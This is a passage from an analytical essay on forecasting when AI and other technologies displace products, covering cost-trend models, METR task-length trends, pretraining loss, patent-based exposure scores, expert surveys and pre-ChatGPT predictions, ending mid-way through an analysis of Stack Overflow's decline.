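Forecasters can often track the cost of a technology for years before it has any customers in the market they care about. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), modelled such costs as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost, *y*, changes by a steady amount μ (the drift) plus a random shock *n*:

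$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \mu + n_{t+1}$$

The shocks have a standard deviation of *K*, and their effects are permanent. If a factory fire makes a component 10 percent more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 10 percent.

A forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the past *m* yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, which contributes τ*K*² to the variance of the error. The estimate of the drift is also slightly off, and the forecaster repeats that mistake in every future year, which contributes τ²*K*²/*m*. Together,

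$$\text{variance of the error} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The part caused by the misjudged drift becomes the larger one as soon as the horizon is longer than the record. For a technology with *K* = 0.15, a typical error (one standard deviation) would put the forecast cost too high or too low by these factors:

| Years ahead | 5-year record | 20-year record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
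| 10 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.6 |

A long record hardly matters for next year's cost but makes a great difference to a forecast 20 years ahead.

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, mostly in chemicals, computer hardware and energy, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. For each past year, they estimated the drift from only the five previous yearly changes, forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. After they adjusted for each technology's volatility, the errors for all 53 followed nearly the same distribution, which was close to the one the theory predicted. They had to allow for correlation between shocks in neighbouring years, which makes the errors somewhat larger than the simple formula implies.

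The errors were often large, but about as large as the method predicted, which is more than Kahn and Wiener achieved. The result applies more narrowly than it may seem to, though, because people tend to keep long cost records for technologies that succeeded, and Farmer and Lafond dropped the 13 that had not clearly improved. A forecaster looking at a young technology does not yet know whether it will clearly improve.

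The method can also estimate the probability that a substitute will be as cheap as an existing product at a given date. Suppose the substitute costs 2.7 times as much, its cost has fallen by about 10 percent a year for 20 years, and *K* is again 0.15. The best guess is that the two will cost the same in ten years. But the formula gives a 9 percent chance that the substitute will be as cheap after five years, 74 percent after 15, and 85 percent after 20. A forecast that reflected this uncertainty would have to cover dates more than 15 years apart, even with an unusually long record. These figures assume that the existing product's cost stays constant. If competition reduces that cost by 3 percent a year, as Rosenberg's sailing ships might lead us to expect, the best guess moves from ten years to about 14.

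Records of AI costs are far shorter. Malo and colleagues found that the cheapest run to solve at least 60 percent of the exercises in Aider, a coding test, cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 in August 2025, a 39-fold drop in eight months. Another eight months at that rate would bring the cost to about 12 cents. With less than a year of data, however, almost any later price would be within the margin of error, and the cheapest run partly depends on which models someone chose to test. The figure also covers only the exercises, and completing them is only one part of the cost of replacing a product.

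### The length of tasks that agents complete

The trend that AI forecasters cite most often measures the length of tasks rather than their cost. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long skilled people need for software tasks and then has AI agents attempt them. Agents succeed more often on short tasks than on long ones. METR estimates the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time and calls it the agent's time horizon. A two-hour horizon means that the agent has an even chance of completing a task that would take an expert two hours, not that it works unattended for two hours.

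OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. The longest horizon in METR's series was 17.4 hours, for a model released in April 2026, but METR considers measurements reliable only up to 16 hours. Malo and colleagues excluded values above that limit and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. They found that the horizon had doubled about every 129 days since 2023 (95 percent interval 102 to 154 days), which is roughly a sevenfold increase each year.

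The fitted line reaches a working week of 40 hours around December 2026. A working month of 167 hours is 2.06 doublings, or 266 days, further along, so the line reaches it around September 2027. The forecaster's choices can matter more than the scatter of the points, and on the same benchmark they can move the date for a working month by almost three years. If the line starts in 2019 instead of 2023, the date moves to November 2028. If the agent has to succeed 80 percent of the time instead of half, it moves to September 2028 with the line from 2023 and August 2030 with the line from 2019.

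Malo and colleagues also tested how well the method would have worked earlier by fitting the line only to leading models released in 2023 and 2024, then comparing it with the eight leading models that followed. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. If each model had been equally likely to fall above or below the line, the chance of all eight falling above it would have been 1 in 256. But the results are not independent, because a single change in how companies trained their models could have lifted all of them, so the test is closer to one large miss than to eight separate ones.

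An error by a factor of 3.6 corresponds to less than two doublings, or about eight months at the 129-day rate. Someone who used the old line to predict when agents would manage a given task would have picked a date that was too late by less than a year or so. That is a small error for a company deciding whether to sign a three-year software contract. Many predictions by Kurzweil and other futurists erred in the opposite direction, giving dates that were too early.

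METR revised its own estimate in the same direction. According to a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, the organisation originally reported a doubling every seven months. It noted then that progress might have sped up in 2024, but only six data points supported that. With data from more models, it found a doubling about every three and a half months. Over one year, the first rate gives 3.3-fold growth and the second about tenfold. Over ten years, the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 145,000, so these trends are much more useful for planning the next year than for long-range forecasting. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, too, an error in the drift grows with every year of the forecast.

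Other measures differ on how much AI progress accelerated, and when. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the research group's index, which combines many tests, began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024. It also reports a 40 percent acceleration in METR's series in October of that year. Both dates roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. A single straight line fitted those scores best. On WeirdML, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not trained their models for such conditions.

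Applying one rate of progress to every market would therefore be a mistake. AI's results on a test that resembles what customers do with a product, if one exists, are a better guide to that product's risk of being replaced. Even an AI that passes such a test may not be good enough. A study summarised in METR's *Notes* found that about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests would not have satisfied the programs' maintainers. Progress has also become harder to measure. METR's series ends in April 2026, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow.

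### A break in pretraining loss

Companies build a language model in stages, and in the first, pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of a text. The usual measure of how well it does so is its loss. If the model gave a probability of *p*ᵢ to the piece that actually came next at position *i*, its loss over *N* pieces is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

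In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure, which it calls log-perplexity, for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same unseen sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The two lines imply that roughly three-fifths of the improvement since 2022 came in the last nine months. Extending the earlier line, which had held for more than three years, would not have predicted this acceleration.

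The exact ratio is less reliable than the change in direction. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary, reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. A few models released within a few months of each other determine the slope of the second line. The result can also depend heavily on the choice of break date. Malo and colleagues fitted a similar model to the number of new packages on crates.io, a library of shared code. When they moved the break month by month between August 2024 and August 2025, the largest estimate of the speed-up was more than twice the smallest.

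Whether the new line will continue depends on what caused the break. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the fast decline comes from catching up and should slow once OpenAI has caught up. Techkoll reports some support for this from METR's comparison with Anthropic. Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, and the decline then sped up less clearly, though the two companies measured loss on different texts. Another possible explanation is that AI has begun to speed up the research, in which case the decline could continue or steepen. There are so few data points after the break that both explanations fit, so the curve can't be used to determine how far to extend the new line.

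It is also unclear what the break means for users. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The loss curve alone would not have shown that improvement, which came during the period when Epoch AI's index accelerated.

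In 2026 the reverse happened, when the trend in loss broke but, Techkoll reports, neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own showed a matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, so a model can improve on tests without predicting text any better. A forecaster estimating when AI will threaten a product therefore has at least two trends to extend, and they changed speed about two years apart.

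### Exposure to other firms' inventions

With all of these models, the forecaster must decide which product or firm is in danger. Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Creative Destruction*, try to estimate the danger from documents. For each year from 1997 to 2019, they scored every American listed company with enough data on how closely other firms' recent inventions resembled the technologies it depended on.

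They began with the patents each firm had received over five years. A language model summarised the patents' abstracts. An embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, then turned the summary into a vector of 3,072 numbers. They did the same with each firm's annual reports, using a language model to separate the technologies a firm sells from those it uses in its own operations.

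They then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}$$

The similarity between two lists equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Suppose each list has only three numbers, for chemistry, optics and electronics. A film maker's technology is (4, 3, 0), a rival's patents on lens coatings are (3, 4, 0), and another firm's patents on digital sensors are (0, 3, 4). The similarity to the film maker's technology is 24/25, or 0.96, for the coatings and 9/25, or 0.36, for the sensors.

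The exposure of firm *i* adds up its similarity to every other firm's inventions, weighted by their value *A*:

$$\text{exposure}_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(\text{inventions}_j,\ \text{technology}_i) \times A_j$$

The value comes from earlier research that estimated it from how share prices moved when the patent office granted the patents, and Kakhbod and colleagues divide it by the inventing firm's total assets. If the sensor patents are worth 30 percent of their owner's assets and the coating patents 5 percent, the sensors add 0.108 to the film maker's exposure and the coatings add 0.048. The weights can therefore correct for the main weakness of text similarity, which is that a replacement technology may work in a completely different way, but only if investors already see the value of the invention.

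The scores for sold and internal technologies were almost identical, so Kakhbod and colleagues combined them. They compared the combined score with firms' later profits, controlling for size, current profitability, industry and other factors. A firm with one standard deviation more exposure had profit growth about 11 percent lower over the next year and 29 percent lower over five years. Average growth in the sample was 3.3 percent over one year and 15.3 percent over five. The more exposed firms also employed fewer people and owned less equipment five years later.

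One standard deviation is a very large difference between competitors, however. In a typical industry and year, firms at the 25th and 75th percentiles differ by only 0.23 standard deviations. If the effect is proportional, the more exposed firm's profit growth would be about 2.4 percent lower after one year and 6.7 percent lower after five. An investor comparing many firms could use a signal of that size, but it is much too small to show that a particular business is about to collapse.

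The method is also better at finding firms that lose ground to competitors than at finding markets that will vanish. It compares firms with others in the same broad sector and year, so it removes anything that hurts the whole sector equally. Over five years, the exposed firms' revenue fell by 31 percent relative to less exposed firms, and their market share fell by 32 percent. Because the two declines were almost equal, their industries were evidently still selling, with competitors making the sales. When pocket calculators ended the slide-rule market, by contrast, a maker could have kept its whole market share and still lost all its slide-rule revenue. The calculation also leaves out firms that fail within five years, because they have no five-year profit growth to include.

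Kakhbod and colleagues illustrate the score with well-known companies, and some of the examples are encouraging. Kodak was more exposed than about 81 percent of consumer-goods firms in 1997–2000 and remained near the top until its bankruptcy. Ford rose from the 39th percentile of carmakers to the 68th as electric cars developed, while Tesla stayed well below it. But Kodak was already selling digital cameras by 1997, and if its annual reports described them, the score would have reflected a threat the company had already identified. The Kodak example provides little evidence about whether the method would have worked in 1978.

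Cisco, a maker of network equipment, is harder to count as a success for the exposure score. The study presents Cisco as a case of displacement by cloud computing, and the company's share of the Ethernet switch market did fall from about 62 percent in 2013 to 55 percent in 2017. But its exposure was below the industry median throughout those years and had fallen to about the 21st percentile by 2017–2019, so a forecaster relying on the score would have considered Cisco fairly safe.

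The 11 and 29 percent figures describe the whole period from 1997 to 2019, so they do not show how well someone could have forecast profits in 2005, for example. The score may also reflect hindsight, because the language models' training data included texts written long after Kodak's bankruptcy. Kakhbod and colleagues told the model that summarised the patents to use only what the abstracts state, which should reduce this risk but may not remove it. A stricter test would be to publish the score for this year's firms and wait to see how they perform.

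The score draws on patents and on the reports that listed American companies must file, so it omits trade secrets, unpatented ways of doing business and anything invented by an unlisted firm. OpenAI was unlisted when it released ChatGPT, so its inventions would not have raised any firm's measured exposure, even if it had patented them. The score also omits Google's decision to make phone navigation free, because no patent described that pricing choice. It can measure the risk only to firms that file these reports, which excludes Tailwind and the company behind Stack Overflow.

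### What each model can forecast

| Model | Capability | Target | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and Pry | No | The forecaster supplies it | Yes, once the newcomer has a few percent | Share lost, if replacement is completed |
| Farmer and Lafond | Cost, with a margin of error | The forecaster supplies it | When the costs will meet | No |
| Task length | Yes, on software tests | No | When agents will pass the tests | No |
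| Pretraining loss | Only the part due to pretraining | No | No | No |
| Kakhbod and colleagues | No | Listed firms at higher risk | Only "within one to five years" | Average loss of profit |

The models work best in sequence. A cost trend can indicate roughly when a substitute will become affordable, and once it has begun to sell, a Fisher–Pry line can project how quickly it will replace the older product. This might have worked fairly well for car navigation units, since forecasters could have followed the price of phones with satellite positioning and then counted the people who used them for directions.

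Someone worried about Stack Overflow at the end of 2021 would have had much less evidence. Chatbots had no measurable share of programmers' questions, and the site's owner had no exposure score. METR had not yet published its series, which now reaches back to models from 2019. Even with that series, a forecaster would have seen only that AI was getting better at software tasks, and would still have had to guess that programmers would use it to replace a website.

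## What forecasters said about AI and software

By the end of 2021, people had spent years publishing predictions about AI that writes text and code. Many of them predicted the right capabilities but often expected them to arrive later than they did. Hardly anyone said which products customers would stop using.

### Frey and Osborne's list of jobs

The best-known forecast, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), estimated that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations that computers could take over, "perhaps over the next decade or two".

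Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they first judged 70 occupations by hand. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought existing technology could do every one of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They then described 702 occupations with nine numbers from O\*NET, a U.S. government database of what jobs require. The numbers measured how much each job depended on things that computers did badly at the time: handling objects in awkward places, creative work, and dealing with people. A statistical classifier learned how the nine numbers related to the 70 marks and gave every occupation a score *f*, which it turned into a probability:

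$$P(\text{automatable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}$$

A score of 0 gives 50 percent, and a score of −3 gives about 5 percent. The classifier's estimates could differ from the labels people had assigned to train it. They had labeled waiters as safe, for example, but the classifier gave waiters a 94 percent chance of being automatable because their nine numbers resembled those of jobs labeled 1.

To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the marks and used it to predict the other half. Its AUC, the measure Tetlock and colleagues used for political forecasts, was 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. But this shows only that its predictions matched the opinions of a few researchers in 2013. If those researchers were wrong about creative work, the classifier's estimates for every occupation repeated their mistake.

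| Occupation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 3.8% |
| Software developers, applications | 4.2% |
| Software developers, systems software | 13% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% |
| Computer programmers | 48% |
| Technical writers | 89% |
| Telemarketers | 99% |

Companies first sold language models for writing and programming, which are at the safe end of this list. In 2021 Jasper began selling marketing copy written by OpenAI's GPT-3, and GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. These products undermine the reason for the low probabilities, which was that creative work would remain difficult for computers for another decade or two. They do not prove the probabilities wrong, because Frey and Osborne were estimating whether a machine could do the whole job, and companies still employ writers and developers.

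Frey and Osborne anticipated more in their text than in their table. They wrote that large databases of code could eventually allow algorithms to learn to write programs from a person's specification, and that these algorithms would probably come to outperform human programmers. That is a fair description of the model behind Copilot, which appeared eight years later. Their classifier couldn't take this prediction into account because its nine inputs described what jobs required, not progress in research.

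The table also correctly scored programmers, who mostly write code to someone else's design, far higher than developers, who also decide what to build. In March 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that programmer employment in the United States had fallen by 27.5 percent in two years, while developer employment had barely changed. However, programmer jobs had been declining long before AI could code, and employers use the two titles loosely.

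Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many jobs would disappear, so their forecast cannot be scored against actual job losses. In a later study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, Georgieff and Milanez (2021) checked similar risk estimates based on the same expert judgments. Across 21 countries, employment grew by 6 percent between 2012 and 2019 in high-risk occupations and by 18 percent in low-risk ones. The ranking was useful for predicting which occupations would grow more slowly, but the high-risk jobs did not vanish in those years.

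In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (October 2023), Frey and Osborne asked whether they had underestimated automation. They concluded that AI could now handle many remote conversations, as well as creative work that recombines existing ideas. They expected telemarketers, call-centre operators and travel agents to vanish. In 2013 they had given travel agents only a 10 percent chance of being automatable.

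They still thought Copilot would not replace programmers. They compared language models to the satellite navigation that let people with little knowledge of a city drive for Uber. Drivers were still needed, but they faced more competition, and existing drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 percent.

Frey and Osborne's forecast of AI capability has held up poorly. They suggested that language models might already be close to their limit, since training text was running short and larger models might not pay for themselves. By April 2026, the length of software task that AI agents could handle in METR's tests had grown from minutes to many hours. Frey and Osborne had made an exception for "major breakthroughs", which may include reasoning models, but that exception makes their forecast hard to prove wrong.

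### When researchers expected AI to write code

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first in a series of surveys of AI researchers about when AI would reach particular capabilities. In 2016, 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences responded. Small groups of them estimated when each of 32 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system to do it within a year.

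| Task | Even chance by | AI could do it by about |
|---|---|---|
| Write readable Python code for a simple algorithm, such as sorting a list | 2024 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | 2023 |
| Translate most texts as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | 2023 or 2024 |

The dates in the last column are partly a matter of judgement. Copilot could write simple sorting programs in 2021. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on a high-school U.S. history exam that includes essays. Translation is harder to date because the question covered most popular languages and most kinds of text. By these dates, the forecasts for code and essays were about three years too late and the one for translation was roughly right, which is good for predictions made eight to ten years ahead.

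The researchers were worse at predicting the order in which AI would master tasks. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop assistant by about 2022, two years before a computer could write a sorting program. Someone relying on the survey would have expected AI to affect laundries before software businesses.

Levermore (2023) judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had been achieved by February 2023, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. Levermore also calculated their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability *p* given to each event and what happened, with *o* equal to 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not:

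$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

The researchers scored 0.21, where lower is better and answering 50 percent every time gives 0.25. When Levermore moved all their dates later or earlier by a factor of 1.5, the score got worse, so the researchers were about right on the overall pace.

The researchers seem to have known much less about which tasks would come first. Someone who knew only that they expected nine successes, and gave every task the same 28 percent chance, would have scored about 0.22. Levermore's method worsens the researchers' score by rounding many of their probabilities down, so their advantage may have been larger. Levermore found that text and code had come faster than the researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

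The forecast dates also depend heavily on how the question is asked and how the answers are combined. Grace and colleagues asked half of the researchers for the year in which AI would reach a given probability of being able to do a task, and the other half for the probability that it could do the task by a given year. The dates in the table combine both. Levermore used only the answers to the first version and took their median, which was seven years for the essay and ten for the code. By that measure, the essay forecast was almost exactly right and the code forecast was five years too late.

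In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked 296 researchers questions similar to those in the earlier survey by Grace and colleagues, and published the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The researchers gave AI an even chance of writing a bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the earlier survey. (Grace and colleagues had originally reported 2049. Zhang and colleagues combined individual answers differently, which probably explains the gap.) Zhang and colleagues suggest that the shift reflected new language models. This was a warning that machines might soon write well, but the paper appeared only in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, which left publishers and sellers of writing software little time to act on it.

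The last survey before ChatGPT, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022), ended in August 2022. The 738 researchers surveyed gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. That date had hardly moved in the previous six years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that a year later it was 2047. The researchers therefore learned a great deal from products that the public saw at the same time as they did.

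The forecasts behind the 2047 date differed widely. Researchers who named a year put machines that could do every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put them 34 years away. A separate group was asked when machines could do every occupation, which sounds nearly the same as every task, and gave a date of 2116.

The 2023 survey also has the item closest to a software product, a website that takes payments, which AI would have to build from specifications without further help. The researchers gave an even chance that AI could do this by 2028. Coding agents could probably do it by 2025. Yet when some of the researchers named an occupation that would be among the last for machines to master, the largest group of answers was in computing and mathematics. That group includes AI research, so the answers may reflect how researchers saw their own work more than how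 they saw ordinary programming.

None of these surveys shows whether researchers foresaw what would happen to a market. For the broadest questions, respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption". A researcher who was sure that AI would write perfect code by 2021, and equally sure that no company would ever pay for it, could have answered every question without revealing the second belief.

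### The tournament that closed a month before ChatGPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which Karger and colleagues described, included both short-run and long-run questions about AI. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts among the participants. They exchanged arguments and worked on their forecasts for four months, making their last changes on 31 October.

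By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had put on four AI results that then occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
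| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' median date for olympiad gold was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. AI reached that level in 2025, three years after they made the forecasts, so their medians were five and ten years too late.

Both groups did badly, but the superforecasters did worse. The experts had given the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. For someone who in 2022 thought the two groups equally likely to understand AI better, that result alone would raise the experts' chance to 79 percent. The other three results also favor the experts, but they add less than independent results would, because the same advances in language models lay behind all of them.

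The superforecasters did show skill on other subjects. Over all 38 questions, they and the experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. The superforecasters also did not underestimate progress in every technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

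The typical forecaster in each group did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the questions favored these rules, because many were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule. Mullins found the same advantage for extending trends in much older forecasts.

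A good record in general forecasting therefore did little to protect forecasters from underestimating AI. If a company had hired the best superforecasters in October 2022 to assess the threat to its product, they would probably have reassured it. Their advice might still have been good if customers kept buying the product, but none of the four AI results shows whether customers would have.

### "AI is going to eat software"

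Individuals made bolder predictions than survey respondents did. In May 2017 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sold the chips that people used to train AI, told *MIT Technology Review* that "software is eating the world, but AI is going to eat software". He was adapting a 2011 slogan of Marc Andreessen's. In the interview Huang was talking mainly about what AI would do for cars and health care, though people now quote the remark as a prophecy. He gave no date. He was right if he meant that AI would become part of most software, but if he meant that companies would stop buying software, that had not happened by 2024, when investment in packaged software was still growing.

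In November 2017, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, argued in his essay *Software 2.0* that for many problems it is easier to collect examples of the right behaviour than to write a program that produces it. He predicted that programmers would increasingly gather and clean data, and that neural networks trained on the data would replace the code. This had already happened in speech recognition and translation.

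Karpathy correctly predicted that neural networks would take over more and more work and that people would write less code by hand, but he did not foresee that machines would write that code instead. The largest effect on the software business came from coding agents, which write ordinary programs in the same languages people used before and have greatly increased the amount of such code. Someone who had acted on the essay might have invested in companies that label training data and neglected tools for writing code.

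The most detailed prediction was Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, an imagined year-by-year history posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2021. For 2022 he described erratic chatbots that people would pay for because they were fun, and programs that chained together several requests to a model to do errands on the internet. For 2023 he described wild excitement, a rush of venture capital into new applications, and models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. All this was close to what happened. But he expected AI to match expert players of the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and Meta's Cicero was already playing at about that level in November 2022. He also devoted much of the later story to AI propaganda, which has so far mattered less than he imagined.

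None of the three named a software product whose customers would leave. Kokotajlo came closest to describing the substitute, a chatbot that would be popular by 2022. Anyone who believed him could have asked what people would stop using once they had it. If somebody published a forecast before November 2022 of how far the number of questions on Stack Overflow would fall, it is not well known.

These three statements are also famous because they now look correct. Many similar ones proved wrong. In 1960 the economist Herbert Simon thought that programmers were more likely to become extinct than powerful, because computers would learn to program themselves. In 1981 a British company released a program generator called The Last One, supposedly the last program anyone would need to buy. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists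 because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025.

Forecasts that named a firm did no better. On 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release, Paul Buchheit, the creator of Gmail, wrote that Google might be only a year or two from "total disruption" because AI would eliminate the search results page. His forecast was much more useful than Huang's because it had a target, a date and a mechanism. But Google's search revenue rose from about $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024.

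Nobody has counted all such statements, so the share that came true is unknown. Simon's is especially hard to score. He was right about the technology, since machines now write much of the world's code, but programming remained a viable career for more than sixty years after his prediction.

The forecasts from before ChatGPT compare as follows on the four parts:

| Forecast | Capability | Target | Date | Outcome |
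|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Right that AI would write programs, wrong that creative work was safe | Occupations | "A decade or two"; none for writing programs | None |
| Researcher survey, 2016 | Right on code, essays and translation | None | Up to three years late | None |
| Huang, 2017 | Too vague to score | All software | None | Unclear |
| Karpathy, 2017 | Partly right | Hand-written code | None | None |
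| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Mostly right | No software product | Mostly close | Money for AI companies, roughly right |
| Tournament, 2022 | Far too low | None in the four AI results | Olympiad gold five to ten years late | None yet |

### Exposure scores and what followed

After ChatGPT, economists turned from whether a computer could do a whole job to how much of the job it could speed up. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, published the most widely used exposure scores in *GPTs are GPTs* (March 2023). People and GPT-4 separately rated thousands of O\*NET tasks. A task counted as directly exposed if a language model could halve the time it took without loss of quality, and as indirectly exposed if that would also require new software built around the model. If *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the shares of a job's tasks in these two groups, the middle version of the score is

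$$\beta = E_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}E_2$$

A job with ten tasks scores 0.6 if four are directly exposed and another four indirectly. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 19 percent of American workers held jobs in which at least half of the tasks were exposed. Writers, translators and web designers were now among the most exposed, although Frey and Osborne had placed writers among the safest workers ten years earlier.

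The scores were a good guide to where people would use AI. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) classified 200,000 conversations with the company's chatbot by the kind of work involved. Its measure of how well AI suited each occupation had a correlation of about 0.7 with the earlier scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Translators ranked highest on the Microsoft measure. This is a fair test because the scores came before the conversations. But the forecast was easier than any from before 2022, because by March 2023 the raters could try the technology themselves.

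The scores were less successful at predicting what happened to workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that, since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. It found no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and found almost no effect on pay or hours. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release.

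These results are compatible, since companies can hire fewer beginners without changing total employment much. Young and older programmers had the same exposure score, but jobs declined for the young and changed little for the older. The score cannot distinguish between these outcomes, and Eloundou and colleagues did not claim that it could. They counted a task as exposed whether AI would replace the worker or help, and they did not forecast when companies would adopt AI.

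Frey and Osborne object to any measure based on the share of tasks that a machine can do. A lamplighter's tasks included carrying a ladder and climbing lampposts, which no machine ever did. An economist who assessed these tasks one by one would have concluded that the job was safe, but electric streetlights, controlled from a substation, made the tasks unnecessary.

The objection is even stronger for products. Stack Overflow's moderators had less to do because people stopped posting questions, not because an AI system took over moderation. For business software, the same exposure score can be consistent with lower or higher sales. If AI speeds up a customer's accountants, the customer may need fewer licences for its accounting program, or it may buy more software to go with the AI. A forecaster who started from exposure scores would still need to know how the seller charges and whether the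 customer has another way to do the work.

### Questions for 2030

Forecasting tournaments could fill this gap, but none appears to have included a question in 2025 or 2026 on the revenue of the software companies that AI threatens, or on whether a named one would survive. In a survey for 2025, the research group AI Digest asked forecasters about the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but those companies sell the new technology, so their revenue is weak evidence of which companies are losing customers. A better question would be easy to write. For example, forecasters could estimate the probability that a particular seller of project-management software will report lower revenue in 2028 than in 2025. They could answer the same question about twenty other sellers, so that they could not do well by predicting a decline for all of them.

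The closest thing to a forecast of displacement comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants also forecast the share of American economic output that will come from software and information services in 2030. The 2030 figure will show whether they foresaw the size of the whole sector, but it may not show whether they foresaw displacement, because sales of AI services could raise the share even as older products lose customers.

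## What happened to the markets AI reached first

Before ChatGPT, forecasters hardly ever named the products that customers would abandon. Market records show which products lost demand, how much they lost, and how early an outsider could have noticed. AI has been affecting programming Q&A, homework help, freelance work and business software for several years, with very different results in each market.

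### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow was shrinking long before ChatGPT. Its best month was March 2014, when programmers posted 207,204 questions, according to PPC Land (2026). The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to about that year. Critics blamed strict moderators, and the site already had answers to most common questions.

Anyone who extended this decline would have been much too optimistic. Malo and colleagues report that questions fell by 36.7 percent between 2017 and 2022, or about 8.7 percent a year. September 2026 came 4.2 years after the middle of 2022, when the average was 112,934 questions a month, so the same rate of decline gives

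$$112{,}934 \times (1-0.367)^{4.2/5} \approx 77{,}000$$

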